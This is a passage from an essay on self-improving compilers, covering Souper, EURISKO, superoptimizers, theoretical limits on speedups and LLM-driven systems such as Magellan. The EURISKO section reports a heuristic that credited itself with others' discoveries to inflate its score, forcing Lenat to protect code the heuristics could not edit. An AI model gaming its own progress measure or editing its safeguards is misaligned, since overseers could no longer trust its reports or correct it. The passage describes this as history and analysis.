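2. It looks for a cheaper way to compute the number, starting with a constant or a value the program already has, then trying one new instruction, then two. A solver, which is a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, finds a combination that gives the right answer for at least one input.
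3. The solver then searches for an input on which the original and the replacement differ. If it proves that there is none, the replacement is safe. If it finds one, Souper excludes that combination and returns to step 2.

In one of the paper's examples, a function takes a whole number and adds 3 if it is a multiple of 4, 2 if it leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, and 1 if it leaves a remainder of 2. The function then returns the new number's remainder, which is always 3, so Souper replaces the calculation with that constant. To do so, Souper has to combine facts from branches that have already merged. The team records these facts in a construct called a blockpc.

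Replacing instructions can backfire if the program still needs the old values elsewhere. When Souper ran automatically, the team therefore let it replace instructions only with constants, which should almost always help. While building LLVM, it found about 7,900 different replacements and made them 85,000 times. The Clang program shrank from 67.2 to 64.3 MB. Much of the saving seems to have come from assertions, which are checks that stop a program if something supposedly impossible happens. Souper proved that many of them could never fail and removed them. With assertions turned off, it saved only about 600 KB.

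The new Clang was also 2 percent slower at compiling C++ with optimization. Sasnauskas and colleagues could not explain this but suspected an unlucky interaction with LLVM's other passes. Their tests on 12 standard benchmark programs show that such interactions happen. Inserting constants made these programs slightly larger in total, because it changed which functions LLVM copied into the places that call them. When the team turned off that copying, all 12 programs shrank. So proving a replacement correct does not show that it makes the program faster, even when the replacement is just a constant.

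More seriously, 92 of about 17,000 tests failed when the team ran the test suite. In every failure they inspected, LLVM or Clang had undefined behaviour, meaning that the code did something whose result C++ does not define, such as reading memory before storing anything in it. An optimizer is allowed to assume that this never happens, so it can break a program that accidentally relies on it. The team believed that this caused the failures but admitted that they lacked strong evidence, and a fault in Souper could also explain them. All the replacements that they saw cause failures used blockpcs, but the Clang that ran 2 percent slower came from a build without blockpcs, so the slowdown and these failures had separate causes.

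In this experiment, the first round made Clang slower, so there was no speedup to feed into a second. Even a faster Clang would have helped Souper little, because most of the time Souper adds to a build is spent in the solver, which is a separate program. Building LLVM and Clang took 13 minutes without Souper and 88 minutes with it. Souper saves the solver's answers, and a repeated build that used them took 14 minutes, but that speedup comes from not repeating the search.

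Souper's discoveries did improve compilers when developers adopted them. Microsoft's Visual C++ team ran it on 15,846 distinct code fragments from the Windows kernel, with a limit of one minute each, and it found more efficient versions of 935. Many of these used optimizations that Visual C++ already included but had not applied. The developers generalized 40 of the rest and added them by hand, which made the kernel about 0.1 percent smaller. LLVM's developers also adopted some of Souper's suggestions. Sasnauskas and colleagues note that each suggestion LLVM adopts leaves less for Souper to find when it runs on its own.

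### EURISKO rewrites its own rules

Souper had to keep Clang's results the same, whereas Lenat's EURISKO was free to change what it did, including the heuristics it used to find new heuristics. Lenat even let the program edit the code that selected its next task, so that it could improve this code as well. He wrote in *EURISKO* (1983) that such edits "always resulted in bugs".

Small changes elsewhere in its code worked better for EURISKO. Lisp has a fast test, EQ, for whether two values are the same object in memory, and a slower one, EQUAL, for whether they have the same contents. EURISKO tried replacing EQUAL with EQ throughout its own code. Most of the replacements caused errors, but a few were improvements. It also found that running EQ just before EQUAL saved time, which exposed a flaw in that version of Lisp. A compiler writer could have made the same changes, and they did not help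 EURISKO find better heuristics.

Other changes did affect how EURISKO searched. It once loosened a heuristic's condition by replacing an "and" with an "or". The new heuristic was considered more often but was no more often useful, so EURISKO deleted it and wrote a rule against making that kind of change. This is recursive self-improvement in the strict sense, though on a very small scale. The heuristic that nearly extreme designs usually win, which came from the 1981 Traveller tournament, also helped EURISKO design a new winning fleet in 1982, after the organizers changed the rules.

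EURISKO scored each heuristic by how useful it had been, and one of the first heuristics it invented soon scored close to the maximum. Lenat found that this heuristic was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another one made a valuable conjecture. Since the heuristics could edit any safeguard, he had to add a small part of the code that they couldn't change. Another heuristic was a rule that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be deleted. By luck, it was among the first that EURISKO deleted. A system that changes how it measures its own progress can thus report strong feedback when there is none.

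EURISKO also had human help. While it designed its Traveller fleets, Lenat reviewed the results about every 12 hours of computing time, removing heuristics he thought bad and rewarding the ones he liked. He gave himself 60 percent of the credit for the win and EURISKO 40 percent, and thought that neither could have won alone. In elementary mathematics, EURISKO ran for 500 hours and produced about 200 interesting new concepts, 11 of them valuable heuristics, but it found no powerful new heuristic for set theory or number theory.

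Yudkowsky blamed the eventual stall on a lack of insight. Lenat's paper, written while he was still hopeful about the program, suggests a more specific difficulty. His earlier program AM invented mathematical concepts by making small changes to short pieces of Lisp, which worked because a small change to a two-line definition often gives another sensible definition. As AM built new concepts out of old ones, the definitions grew to half a page, and changes to them seldom made sense. Lenat had the same problem with heuristics, and got useful results only after breaking their code into labelled parts, which cut the average piece from 60 lines to 3. By then EURISKO needed a new kind of part for about every seven heuristics it found. If this is right, k falls as a system's creations become more complicated, unless the system also keeps improving the language it writes them in.

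Ken Haase, who rebuilt parts of AM and EURISKO at MIT, argues in *Discovery Systems* (1987) that discovery halts when a program cannot build further concepts from its new ones. One of AM's heuristics looked for a standard form for things that count as equivalent. Applied to lists of the same length, it produced the concept that Lenat named "numbers". This was AM's most important step, but the heuristic was never useful again, because it could handle only a few built-in kinds of equivalence between lists and the numbers it had produced had no structure for it to work on.

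For decades, outsiders had to take Lenat's word for most of this. *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009) complained that nobody had confirmed the results, as far as its writer knew, and that Lenat had not released the source code. White_Flame recounts in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that the code turned up in a public archive in 2023, after Lenat's death. Another enthusiast has since run EURISKO almost unchanged, but running it does not by itself show how much of its success depended on Lenat's pruning.

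### Compilers that evolve

In EURISKO, most changes to large pieces of code broke something. Williams (2013), in *Evolution of Tail-Call Optimization in a Population of Self-Hosting Compilers*, found a way for compilers to change their own source code and usually still work. Each compiler in a population of 200 reproduces by compiling its own source code, and random mutations alter that source between generations.

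The compilers start without an optimization closely related to the one in the LISP 1.5 compiler. When a function ends by calling another function, the program doesn't need to save its place, because it has nothing left to do there. A compiler that recognizes such calls can leave out the instructions that save and restore that place. But the code that recognizes them makes the compiler's source longer, so the optimization reduces the work of compiling the compiler itself only if it saves more than it adds.

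Two kinds of mutation make the change possible. One replaces an expression with two copies of it and a random test that chooses which copy runs. Both copies give the same result, so this mutation slows the compiler but never breaks it. The other removes code at random, which usually breaks the compiler but occasionally trims one of the two copies in a way that makes the random test useful.

If Williams had always selected the fastest compilers, this would have worked against the first kind of mutation before the second could use it. The experiment therefore alternated every ten generations between favouring compilers with more tests in their code that were sometimes true and sometimes false, and favouring those that reproduced with less work. A process that accepts only immediate improvements can get stuck even when a much better version is two changes away.

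Every new compiler also had to pass a check that resembles GCC's comparison of stages 2 and 3. The compiler compiled itself to produce a daughter, the daughter produced a granddaughter, and the two had to contain the same number of instructions. This check is weaker than comparing the files but takes much less work.

The original compiler executed 551 return instructions, Williams's measure of computational work, each time it reproduced. The best version executed 183, even though it had more source code to compile. It appeared within 100 generations in 81 of 100 runs, after 36 generations on average. The full optimization has two parts, one for function calls with one input and one for calls with two. In about a third of the successful runs, the parts arose in separate lines of compilers and came together when two compilers exchanged code.

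A compiler can move past its fixed point without a person writing the new pass. Williams still chose the kinds of mutation, the two goals and when to switch between them. The faster compilers were more likely to pass on their code, but they did not get more generations or better mutations, so their speed did not help the search. For future work, Williams suggests moving the mutation rules into the compilers' own source code, which would let evolution also change how it produces new variants.

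## How much speed is left when a program's meaning must stay fixed

Williams's evolving compilers cut their own work by two thirds, but they did so by finding an optimization that programmers had known for decades. A mature compiler already includes that optimization and many others, so it may have little speed left to gain.

### The pace of improvement

In 1998 the compiler researcher Todd Proebsting proposed a half-joking counterpart to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Under Proebsting's law, better compilers double the speed of typical programs every 18 years, or about 4 percent a year. He assumed that about 36 years of work on optimization had made programs run about four times as fast, which is two doublings. He suggested that researchers might do more good by making programmers more productive.

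In *On Proebsting's Law*, Scott (2001) measured the speedup from optimization, which had been guessed to be fourfold. He compiled a standard set of benchmarks with optimization turned off, ran them on a workstation, and compared the results with the best speeds the manufacturer had published for a nearly identical machine. With optimization, eight programs that work mostly with whole numbers ran 3.3 times as fast on average, and one of them, GCC, ran 2.8 times as fast. Nine scientific programs, which work mostly with fractions, ran 8.1 times as fast on average.

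Scott counts 45 years of research, starting in 1955. Spread evenly over that time, the gain is a little under 3 percent a year on the whole-number programs and nearly 5 percent on the scientific ones. He expected hardware to provide about 60 percent a year.

Scott's baseline makes these figures hard to interpret. Even with optimization off, the manufacturer's compiler cleaned up short runs of instructions and chose among alternatives by their efficiency. Its "unoptimized" code was therefore better than a 1955 compiler's, which makes the total gain look too small. The unoptimized runs of the scientific programs used a different compiler, GNU Fortran, so part of the 8.1 may be a difference between compilers. Two programs that sped up about 17 times also raise that average; the other seven averaged 5.6. Dividing the total gain by 45 years doesn't show whether progress was slowing down, because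 the result would be the same if nearly all the gains had come before 1970.

In *Future Directions for Optimizing Compilers* (2018), Lopes and Regehr reject this kind of test because "unoptimized" has no objective meaning. They think 4 percent a year probably overstates what compilers have gained. A better test would run the same programs on the same machine with compilers of different ages. This is difficult over long periods because every compiler has to support that machine and those programs.

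Kapoulkine (2022), in *On Proebsting's Law*, compiled a library for processing 3D models with the versions of Clang and LLVM from April 2010 and August 2020. By Proebsting's law, the newer compiler's code should have been 1.5 times as fast. At a common optimization setting, ten of twelve algorithms got faster, by up to about a third, and two got about 5 percent slower. The average gain was 13 percent, or a little over 1 percent a year. The newer compiler also took 2.2 times as long to compile the library. A programmer using Clang to build Clang would notice the extra compile time more than the 13 percent gain in speed.

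The library's author had already tuned its code by hand using profilers, which may have left the compiler less to do. Kapoulkine jokes that the law should give a doubling time of 50 years and growing, but he spent one evening on the test and warns against reading much into it.

A similar test of Racket, a relative of Lisp, gave the opposite result. *Racket performance improvement over 17 years* (2021) compares Racket as of February 2021 with its predecessor from January 2004. A program that draws a fractal took 18.6 seconds on the old version and 1.2 on the new one, which is 15.7 times as fast. A version of the program that used newer language features took a quarter of a second, and one that also ran in parallel took half that.

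| Test | What it compared | Speedup | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scott, whole-number programs | optimization on and off, over 45 years of research | 3.3 | 26 years |
| Scott, scientific programs | the same, with two different compilers | 8.1 | 15 years |
| Kapoulkine | Clang from 2010 and 2020, one library | 1.13 | about 60 years |
| Racket | versions from 2004 and 2021, one program | 15.7 | 4.3 years |

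One benchmark cannot establish a general rate, but it does show that compilers can sometimes improve quickly. The Racket developers had replaced the whole implementation, and according to the comparison, smaller changes probably could not have produced such a gain. Clang was already competing with mature C++ compilers in 2010 and had less room to improve. A speedup therefore depends on how inefficient the starting point was, and Racket could not keep up a rate of 15.7 for long.

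All of these tests also leave out one benefit of better compilers. The Racket comparison attributes to Regehr the point that compiler work mostly makes new code fast, rather than speeding up code from 20 years ago. Programmers can write in a more convenient style because the compiler removes the slowdown that style would otherwise cause. This gain goes into Tyler's loop of people and tools, so a test that reruns an old program will miss it.

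### What compilers leave to programmers

Slow progress might mean that there is little speed left, or that compilers are bad at finding it. For at least one program, compilers had missed much of the available speed. *There's plenty of room at the Top* (Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues, 2020) starts with a simple Python program that multiplies two large matrices, which are square tables of numbers. Leiserson recalls in an interview with MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science laboratory, that this program took about six hours for tables of 4,000 rows and columns, while the final version took less than half a second. Hennessey (2020) rounds the gains to factors of 50, 7, 20 and 9 in a talk on future processors, which multiply to 63,000.

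Lecture slides from MIT CSAIL work through the same task in smaller steps, with slightly different times:

| Version | Running time (seconds) | Gain over the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | |
| Java | 2,387 | 8.8 |
| C | 1,156 | 2.1 |
| Loops in a different order | 178 | 6.5 |
| Compiler optimization turned on | 54.6 | 3.3 |
| Loops run in parallel | 3.04 | 18 |
| Matrices divided into blocks | 1.30 | 2.3 |
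| Compiler uses vector instructions | 0.70 | 1.9 |
| Programmer chooses vector instructions | 0.39 | 1.8 |

The order of the loops matters because a computer fetches memory in chunks of neighbouring numbers. C stores a matrix row by row, so a loop that runs down a column uses one number from each chunk and discards the rest. A different order lets the loop run along the rows and use every number in each chunk. Dividing the matrices into blocks also helps, because a small block fits in the processor's fastest memory and stays there until the program has finished with it. Running the loops in parallel spreads the work over many processor cores (Leiserson and colleagues used a machine with 18). A vector instruction does the same arithmetic on several numbers at once.

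The compiler's two steps make the program about 6 times as fast, out of a total speedup of about 53,000 times. That is 2.6 of the 15.7 doublings in speed. These figures somewhat understate the compiler's contribution, because moving from Python to C speeds up the program only if a compiler translates the C well. But people had to rewrite the program in C first, and they also had to reorganize the loops and split up the matrices.

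In principle, a compiler could make several of these changes itself. The new loop order does the same multiplications and gives the same answer, but the compiler would have to prove that and predict that the change is worthwhile. Other changes are forbidden unless the programmer allows them. For example, the order of additions can affect a sum because computers round fractions. In the usual floating-point format, adding 10²⁰, −10²⁰ and 1 from left to right gives 1, but adding the last two numbers first gives 0 because the 1 is lost to rounding. A compiler that must keep every result the same therefore can't reorder a sum, even if the programmer knows that tiny rounding differences don't matter and could reorder it by hand.

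The gains run out even in this example. The fastest version reaches 42 percent of the machine's peak arithmetic rate, so unless someone finds a method that needs less arithmetic, no rewriting can make it more than 2.4 times faster on the same machine. Intel's expert-written library takes 0.41 seconds, about the same as the fastest version. Leiserson says most applications will gain less than this one. In the abstract of *There’s Plenty of Room at the Top*, he and his colleagues call improvements of this kind "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic" and expect diminishing returns.

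### Searching every program

For very short pieces of code, a superoptimizer can determine exactly how much improvement is left. Massalin described the first tool of that name in *Superoptimizer* (1987). It generates every program of one instruction, then every program of two, and so on, until one computes the same function as the original. Because it tries shorter programs first, the one it finds is the shortest possible with the allowed instructions.

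Massalin's main example is a function that returns 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative number and 0 for zero. The C compiler on a Sun workstation produced nine instructions for it, including jumps for the different cases. Massalin thought that most programmers would need eight and clever ones six. The superoptimizer found a program with four instructions and no jumps. The program uses the carry, a single binary digit in which the processor records whether the last addition or subtraction overflowed. Let x be the input and y a second number with any starting value:

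| Instruction | x negative | x zero | x positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add x to itself, which moves its sign into the carry | carry = 1 | carry = 0 | carry = 0 |
| Subtract y and the carry from y | y = −1 | y = 0 | y = 0 |
| Negate x, which sets the carry unless x is zero | carry = 1 | carry = 0 | carry = 1 |
| Add y and the carry to y | y = −1 | y = 0 | y = 1 |

No shorter program exists for this function on that processor. The shortest program may not be the fastest, though. For absolute values, Massalin gives a program without jumps that is longer than the usual one but might run faster on processors that execute jumps slowly.

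Massalin's first version compared programs by turning them into logical formulas. It could check only about 40 programs a second and found programs of up to three instructions. The later version ran each program on a few well-chosen inputs, beginning with −1000, 0 and 456 in the example above. Almost every wrong program fails the first or second test, so this version could check 50,000 programs a second. A wrong program could still pass every test, so Massalin inspected the results by hand and had not yet found an incorrect one.

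The search still becomes impossible very quickly. If there are c choices for each instruction, there are cⁿ programs of length n. Massalin's longer searches allowed only 10 to 15 kinds of instruction, according to Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken (2012), in *Stochastic Superoptimization*, while a modern 64-bit Intel processor has nearly 400. At 50,000 programs a second, and ignoring the choice of which numbers each instruction works on, the times are as follows:

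| Length | Programs with 10 choices | Time | Programs with 400 choices | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁴ | 0.2 seconds | 2.6 × 10¹⁰ | 6 days |
| 8 | 10⁸ | 33 minutes | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | 400 million years |
| 12 | 10¹² | 230 days | 1.7 × 10³¹ | 10¹⁹ years |

Massalin's search reached programs of 12 instructions in several hours by skipping any program that contained a wasteful sequence, such as copying the same value twice. It could run about a billion tests in that time, so it must have skipped at least 99.9 percent of the 10¹² candidates.

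Faster computers help an exhaustive search surprisingly little. Doubling the speed lengthens the programs within reach by less than a third of an instruction with 10 choices for each instruction, and by about a ninth with 400. With 400 choices, a computer a million times as fast can search programs only two instructions longer in the same time. Yudkowsky's assumption that gains grow in proportion to the amount of searching therefore looks generous.

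### Random search

Schkufza and colleagues optimized longer programs by giving up the guarantee of finding the best version. Their superoptimizer, STOKE, repeatedly makes random changes to a program and scores each version. The score rises with the number of wrong bits in the program's output on 32 test inputs and with its estimated running time.

1. STOKE proposes a random change, such as replacing an instruction, altering one of the values it works on, or swapping two instructions.
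2. If the cost falls or stays the same, STOKE keeps the change.
3. If the cost rises by d, STOKE keeps the change with probability e^(−βd), where β is 0.1. A rise of 10 thus has a 37 percent chance, and a rise of 50 less than 1 percent.
4. When the program passes all the tests, a solver tries to prove that it is equivalent to the original. If the proof fails, the solver supplies an input on which the two differ, and STOKE adds it to the tests.

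Accepting some bad changes lets the search escape from programs that no single change can improve. Testing programs before sending them to the solver also saves time, because STOKE could run almost 500,000 tests a second, while the solver could check far fewer than 100 programs a second.

When the search started from a compiler's unoptimized code, it regularly matched the quality of GCC's optimized code but rarely that of an expert's. The reason was clearest in a routine from the cryptography library OpenSSL that multiplies a 64-bit number by another made of two 32-bit halves, then adds two more numbers to the result. GCC's version does four multiplications and combines them. The processor can do the whole multiplication with one instruction, but no series of small improvements leads from GCC's version to one that uses it. Williams's evolving compilers had the same difficulty with changes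 that help only when made together.

Schkufza and colleagues therefore added a separate phase that starts from random instructions and ignores speed until it finds a correct program. Each phase ran for 30 minutes on a cluster of 40 machines. The result for OpenSSL had 11 instructions and ran 1.6 times as fast as GCC's code, slightly faster than the version that experts had written by hand. The team believed their result was the fastest possible, but a random search cannot prove that, whereas Massalin's exhaustive search could prove that a program was the shortest possible.

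The random phase works only if partly correct programs score better than wrong ones. It failed on 3 of 25 small puzzles, including rounding a number up to the next power of two. The correct answer to that puzzle always has a single 1 in binary, so a program that always returns 0 gets all but one digit right and receives a nearly perfect score.

STOKE also could not restructure loops. In a test program that doubles every number in a list, it improved the instructions inside the loop but left an unnecessary memory access in every iteration, and the resulting code was slower than GCC's.

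A large gain on a short piece of code may improve the whole program only slightly. If the piece takes a tenth of the running time, making it 1.6 times as fast speeds up the program by only 4 percent. Cabrera Arteaga, Donde and colleagues (2020), in *Superoptimization of WebAssembly Bytecode*, used Souper to try to shrink 12 complete programs of 15 to 200 lines. Even with the best of four settings for each program, the median saving was 0.33 percent. Three programs stayed the same, and one grew from 875 instructions to 903, because Souper estimated costs on LLVM's intermediate code and the later translation undid the saving.

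In Souper's best case, a program shrank from 45 instructions to 21. The program searches for the smallest number whose square ends in 269,696, a puzzle posed by Charles Babbage. Souper's solver found that the answer is always 25,264 and replaced the search with that number. So a tool that must preserve a program's results can occasionally remove nearly all the computation, but only when the results never vary.

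### Regehr's self-improving compilers

People wrote the superoptimizers and chose what to do with their discoveries. Regehr, who also worked on Souper, wants to automate that part too. In *Dataflow Analyses and Compiler Optimizations that Use Them, for Free*, he describes self-improving compilers as a major goal of his research group and expects that taking people out of the process would make it "orders of magnitude faster".

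The plan is a loop, which Lopes and Regehr set out in more detail. A superoptimizer finds optimizations that the compiler misses on a representative set of programs. A second tool turns each optimization into a general rule, and a third builds the rules into the compiler. The superoptimizer then looks for optimizations that the new compiler still misses.

The second step is necessary because a superoptimizer's discoveries are very specific. For example, Lopes and Regehr take a 32-bit number x, shift it 31 places to the left, shift it 31 places back and add 1. The first shift removes everything except the last binary digit, and the second copies that digit into all 32 places, which gives 0 if x is even and −1 if it is odd. Adding 1 gives 1 for even numbers and 0 for odd ones. Souper found that the same result takes only two operations, flipping the last digit and then erasing the others. But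 this replacement applies only to 32-bit numbers and shifts of 31 places. A human author would notice that it works for numbers of any width if both shifts are one place less than the width. A tool called Alive-Infer can derive this condition automatically.

Such a loop could take over a lot of work. In 2018 the part of LLVM that makes these small replacements had 30,000 lines of handwritten C++, and one testing tool had found more bugs there than in any other LLVM file. If the rules came with proofs, many of those bugs could not occur. Some optimizations would help too few programs to justify a compiler team's time, but an automatic search might make them worthwhile.

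Regehr would extend the loop to the analyses that tell a compiler when an optimization is safe. If a compiler can prove that x is always between 5 and 15, it can leave out the check that x is a valid position in a list of 20 items. Such proofs require a rule for every instruction. The rule for addition is that if one number is between a and b and another is between c and d, their sum is between a + c and b + d, as long as nothing overflows. The rules for multiplication and for operations on individual bits are much harder to get right, but researchers have shown that a program can generate them. People would still have to define what the facts mean and choose the programs to optimize for.

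Good rules can still interact badly. Lopes and Regehr give the example of a function that computes −a and −b, then both their difference and their sum. Rewriting the difference as b − a and the sum as −(a + b) saves one operation, because the function no longer needs −a and −b. Neither rewrite saves anything alone. LLVM makes the second one anyway because it may make another rewrite possible, but this adds an operation if the function needs −a and −b for something else. A reader of Regehr's post asked whether an automatic loop might get stuck with a set of rules that no single addition improves, and nothing in the plan rules that out.

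Regehr's forecast is also about the pace of improvement rather than the total. At the rate Kapoulkine measured, 50 years of compiler work would make programs about 1.8 times as fast. A machine that did the same work in six months would produce the same speedup, and further improvements would have to come from somewhere else. An automatic search could raise the total by finding optimizations that people would have missed, but the experiments with whole programs give little sign that the small replacements Souper makes could add much speed.

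### The full employment theorem

The halting problem rules out a compiler that always finds the shortest program. A construction like Strachey's goes further and turns any given compiler into a better one. Compiler writers can therefore never finish their work, and they jokingly call this consequence of the halting problem the full employment theorem.

Let C be any compiler that always finishes and always preserves meaning. Let LOOP be a program with one instruction, which jumps to itself forever, and suppose that no other program as short as this runs forever. Now write a program P that takes no input, prints nothing and works as follows:

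1. P runs C on P's own text.
2. If the result is LOOP, P stops.
3. If the result is anything else, P runs forever.

If C turned P into LOOP, P would stop. But LOOP never stops, so C would have changed the program's meaning, which it never does. So C must turn P into something else, which means P runs forever. LOOP is therefore equivalent to P and shorter than what C produced.

We can improve C by adding one rule that outputs LOOP if the input is P and otherwise does what C does. The new compiler, C′, is correct, never worse than C, and better on P. But the same construction gives a program P′ that C′ fails to shorten. Another rule fixes that, and this can be repeated without end.

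Each of these improvements is easy to find and looks enormous, because P contains a whole compiler and shrinks to a single instruction. But they are all worthless, because P does nothing and never stops. The theorem would hold whether today's compilers produced code within 1 percent of the best possible speed for every program people use, or code 1,000 times slower than the best.

It also depends on programs with loops and unlimited memory. Code without loops always stops, and for such code Massalin's method would find the shortest program if it checked every candidate properly and had enough time. In practice, the search takes too long to finish well before undecidability becomes relevant.

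### Blum's speed-up theorem

Manuel Blum proved a stronger result in 1967. The improvements in the full employment theorem could each affect a single program, but Blum showed that some tasks have no fastest program at all, even if constant factors don't count. Choose any computable function r, however fast it grows. Then there is a task with yes-or-no answers such that, for every program that performs it, another program performs it too and satisfies

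r(new running time) ≤ old running time

for all but finitely many inputs. With r(t) = 2ᵗ, the new running time is at most the logarithm of the old one. The theorem then applies to the new program as well, so there is another that is exponentially faster still, and the series never ends.

On any particular input, however, the speedup soon ends. Suppose the first program takes 65,536 steps. The second takes at most 16, the third 4, the fourth 2 and the fifth 1, and no program can take less than one step. Later programs in the series can be faster only on other, usually larger, inputs, so this input must be an exception to their speedup. The theorem doesn't limit how many exceptions there are, and they could include every input that anyone will ever use.

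Most useful tasks have no such speedup. A program that adds up n numbers has to read them all, which takes at least n steps, and the obvious program takes only a small multiple of that. Blum built his tasks to allow the speedup. Roughly, each task is defined by going through a list of all programs and choosing answers that differ from those of any program that finishes too quickly, so no fast program can perform the task. A program that does perform it spends most of its time simulating the programs on the list. A faster one stores in a table how the task treats the first hundred of them and skips those simulations, and one with a table for the first thousand is faster still.

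Each table is finite, so it exists. But filling it in requires knowing which programs on the list will ever finish quickly enough to matter, and no algorithm can determine that in general. In 1971 Blum proved that no general method can turn a program into one that is significantly faster on all but finitely many inputs, even for tasks where a faster program always exists.

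## What AI adds when it rewrites compilers

Blum proved that no general method can speed up every program that has a faster equivalent, so each improvement has to come from a person or a search. Language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and code, can now write compiler passes too. They change the returns on this work if they find speedups that people missed, or if each discovery makes the next one easier.

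DeepMind's AlphaDev, an earlier kind of AI, had already made a small contribution in 2023. It treated programming as a game in which each move added one machine instruction, and programs scored higher for sorting numbers correctly and quickly. It found shorter routines for sorting three or five numbers, which LLVM's developers added to their C++ library. DeepMind reported that sorting became up to 70 percent faster for very short lists, but only about 1.7 percent faster for lists of more than 250,000 numbers.

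### Magellan's inlining rule

Inlining replaces a call to a function with a copy of the function's code. This saves the work of making the call and often lets other passes simplify the copy, but every copy takes up space. Choosing the best set of calls to inline is too hard to do exactly in a large program, so compilers rely on rules of thumb. Chen, Novikov and colleagues (2026), in *Magellan*, describe a system built at Google that writes new rules for LLVM. It works in a loop:

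1. A language model edits the C++ code of the rule. It writes the logic but leaves numbers, such as the size above which a function is too big to copy, as adjustable settings.
2. Magellan rebuilds LLVM with the new rule, compiles a large program with it, and measures how small or how fast that program is.
3. A separate tuning program tries other values for the settings while the logic stays the same.
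4. The results go to AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that evolves code, which picks promising versions for the language model to change next.

LLVM's existing code checks that inlining a call is allowed before using the rule to decide whether to inline it. A bad rule can make a program large or slow but not incorrect, so nobody has to prove the rule correct.

Magellan's first goal was to make programs smaller. It started from a rule that never inlined anything and tested new versions on one of Google's internal search applications. In one version of the experiment, the rule could use only 38 facts about each call, which engineers had chosen in advance. This restriction helped the search at first but limited it later. The rule improved quickly, then levelled off when the program was 4.27 percent smaller than with LLVM's own rule. In the other version, the language model could look up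 any information LLVM has about the program. That search started from a worse position but reached 5.23 percent after a day and a half.

The tuning program saved a lot of time. When the language model chose both the logic and the numbers, more than 65 percent of its attempts were invalid. When the tuning program chose the numbers, that share fell to 13 percent, and the search passed 5 percent in about five hours.

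The winning rule has 143 lines of logic, compared with 2,115 in LLVM's. It readily inlines functions that the program calls from only one place, because that removes both the call and the separate function. LLVM's rule mostly limits inlining to keep programs small. The difference in length overstates Magellan's advantage, though, because LLVM's rule also has to make programs fast, and Chen and colleagues doubt that a rule designed for both goals would stay so short.

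Google already had a neural network, trained about two years earlier, that did better than LLVM's handwritten rule. On more than ten other programs, Magellan's rule saved 8.79 percent on average and the neural network saved 8.52 percent. An older automatic method could therefore already save most of the space that people had missed. Here Magellan mainly added convenience, because engineers can read and maintain its 143 lines of C++ more easily than a neural network.

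Magellan also worked on register allocation, which decides which values stay in the processor's few fastest storage slots. LLVM ranks the values by a complex set of priorities. Magellan ended up giving them all the same priority, and the test program performed only 0.15 percent worse, so years of work on the priorities had made almost no difference, at least on that program.

### A faster Clang

Magellan's second goal for inlining was to make Clang, the compiler built on LLVM, run faster. The experiment is a modern version of the compiler that compiles itself, with a language model writing the new pass. The baseline was hard to beat because Google's engineers had already optimized Clang using profiles of its own runs.

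| Language model | Starting rule | Clang's speed compared with LLVM's own rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | never inline | levelled off about 2.4% slower |
| Gemini 3 Pro | never inline | no faster after 100 rounds |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro's best rule | 0.61% faster |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's search levelled off after 60 rounds. The newer model's 100 rounds from scratch took about a week. When the newer model started instead from the older one's best rule, it beat LLVM's inlining rule, so the earlier searches had levelled off because of their own limits, not because inlining couldn't be improved further. From those two searches alone, someone might have concluded that LLVM's rule was close to the best possible.

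In Yudkowsky's example of a compiler that searches under a time limit, every round starts from the same source code. Magellan's third search instead built on what an earlier search had found. The experiment doesn't show how much the earlier model's 60 rounds helped, because Gemini 3 Pro might have reached the same point without them, given more time. The gain is also small for a measurement that Chen and colleagues call noisy.

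The improvement needed a better language model, which Google's researchers had built separately. It did not come from Clang's extra speed. Magellan spends much of its time compiling and running Clang, so a Clang that is 0.61 percent faster could save at most about an hour in a week of searching. Under Yudkowsky's generous assumption that gains grow in proportion to the amount of searching, the feedback factor k would be about 0.006, and a second round would add less than 0.004 percentage points.

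At the rate Kapoulkine measured for Clang, people take about six months to gain 0.61 percent. Magellan may have found its gain in a few weeks, although the two tests measured different things. This fits Regehr's forecast that automation would speed up compiler work. It is weaker evidence that automation would raise the total gain, since improving a single pass could add less than 1 percent.

### New rules for small replacements

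Regehr's plan for a self-improving compiler needs a tool that turns one specific discovery into a general rule. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026) built such a tool around a language model in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations*. It generalizes peephole optimizations, which replace a few neighbouring instructions with more efficient ones.

One of their examples starts with a number x, flips the binary digits of x wherever 173 has a 1, erases every digit except where 94 has a 1, and then flips digits again using 57. The same result takes only two operations, erasing with 94 and flipping with 53. The general rule works for any three numbers A, B and C in place of 173, 94 and 57. The compiler can erase with B straight away, then flip with a number D that it works out in advance:

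D = (A and B) xor C

Here "and" keeps the binary digits that are 1 in both numbers, and "xor" keeps those that are 1 in exactly one. Applying "and" to 173 and 94 gives 12, and applying "xor" to 12 and 57 gives 53.

The language model suggests rules like this, and a solver tries to prove that each one preserves the program's results. Another tool estimates whether the rule saves time. If either check fails, the model gets the reason and tries again, so a wrong guess only wastes some time. The system generalized 90 of 102 optimizations. Of the 81 that dealt only with whole numbers, it generalized 74, while Hydra, an older tool that searches without a language model, generalized 35.

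Building a rule into the compiler is harder to check. In *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents (language models that can also edit files and run programs) to recreate 19 improvements that LLVM's developers had made, using the original reports. One report concerned shifting the number 4 to the right by x places, which makes the last binary digit 1 only when x is 2. LLVM's developers wrote a rule that covered every power of two, as well as numbers like 15, which is 1111 in binary and keeps a 1 at the end whenever x is less than 4. One agent handled the powers of two but missed the numbers like 15.

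No agent matched the developers in both reliability and the number of programs sped up. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made changes that were as reliable as theirs but sped up far fewer programs. Gemini 3 Flash sped up about as many programs as the developers did, but more of its changes were wrong or made code slower. LLVM's own tests rarely caught these mistakes. Newer models may do better, but showing that will still require a stricter check than those tests.

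### SuperCoder and the limits of testing

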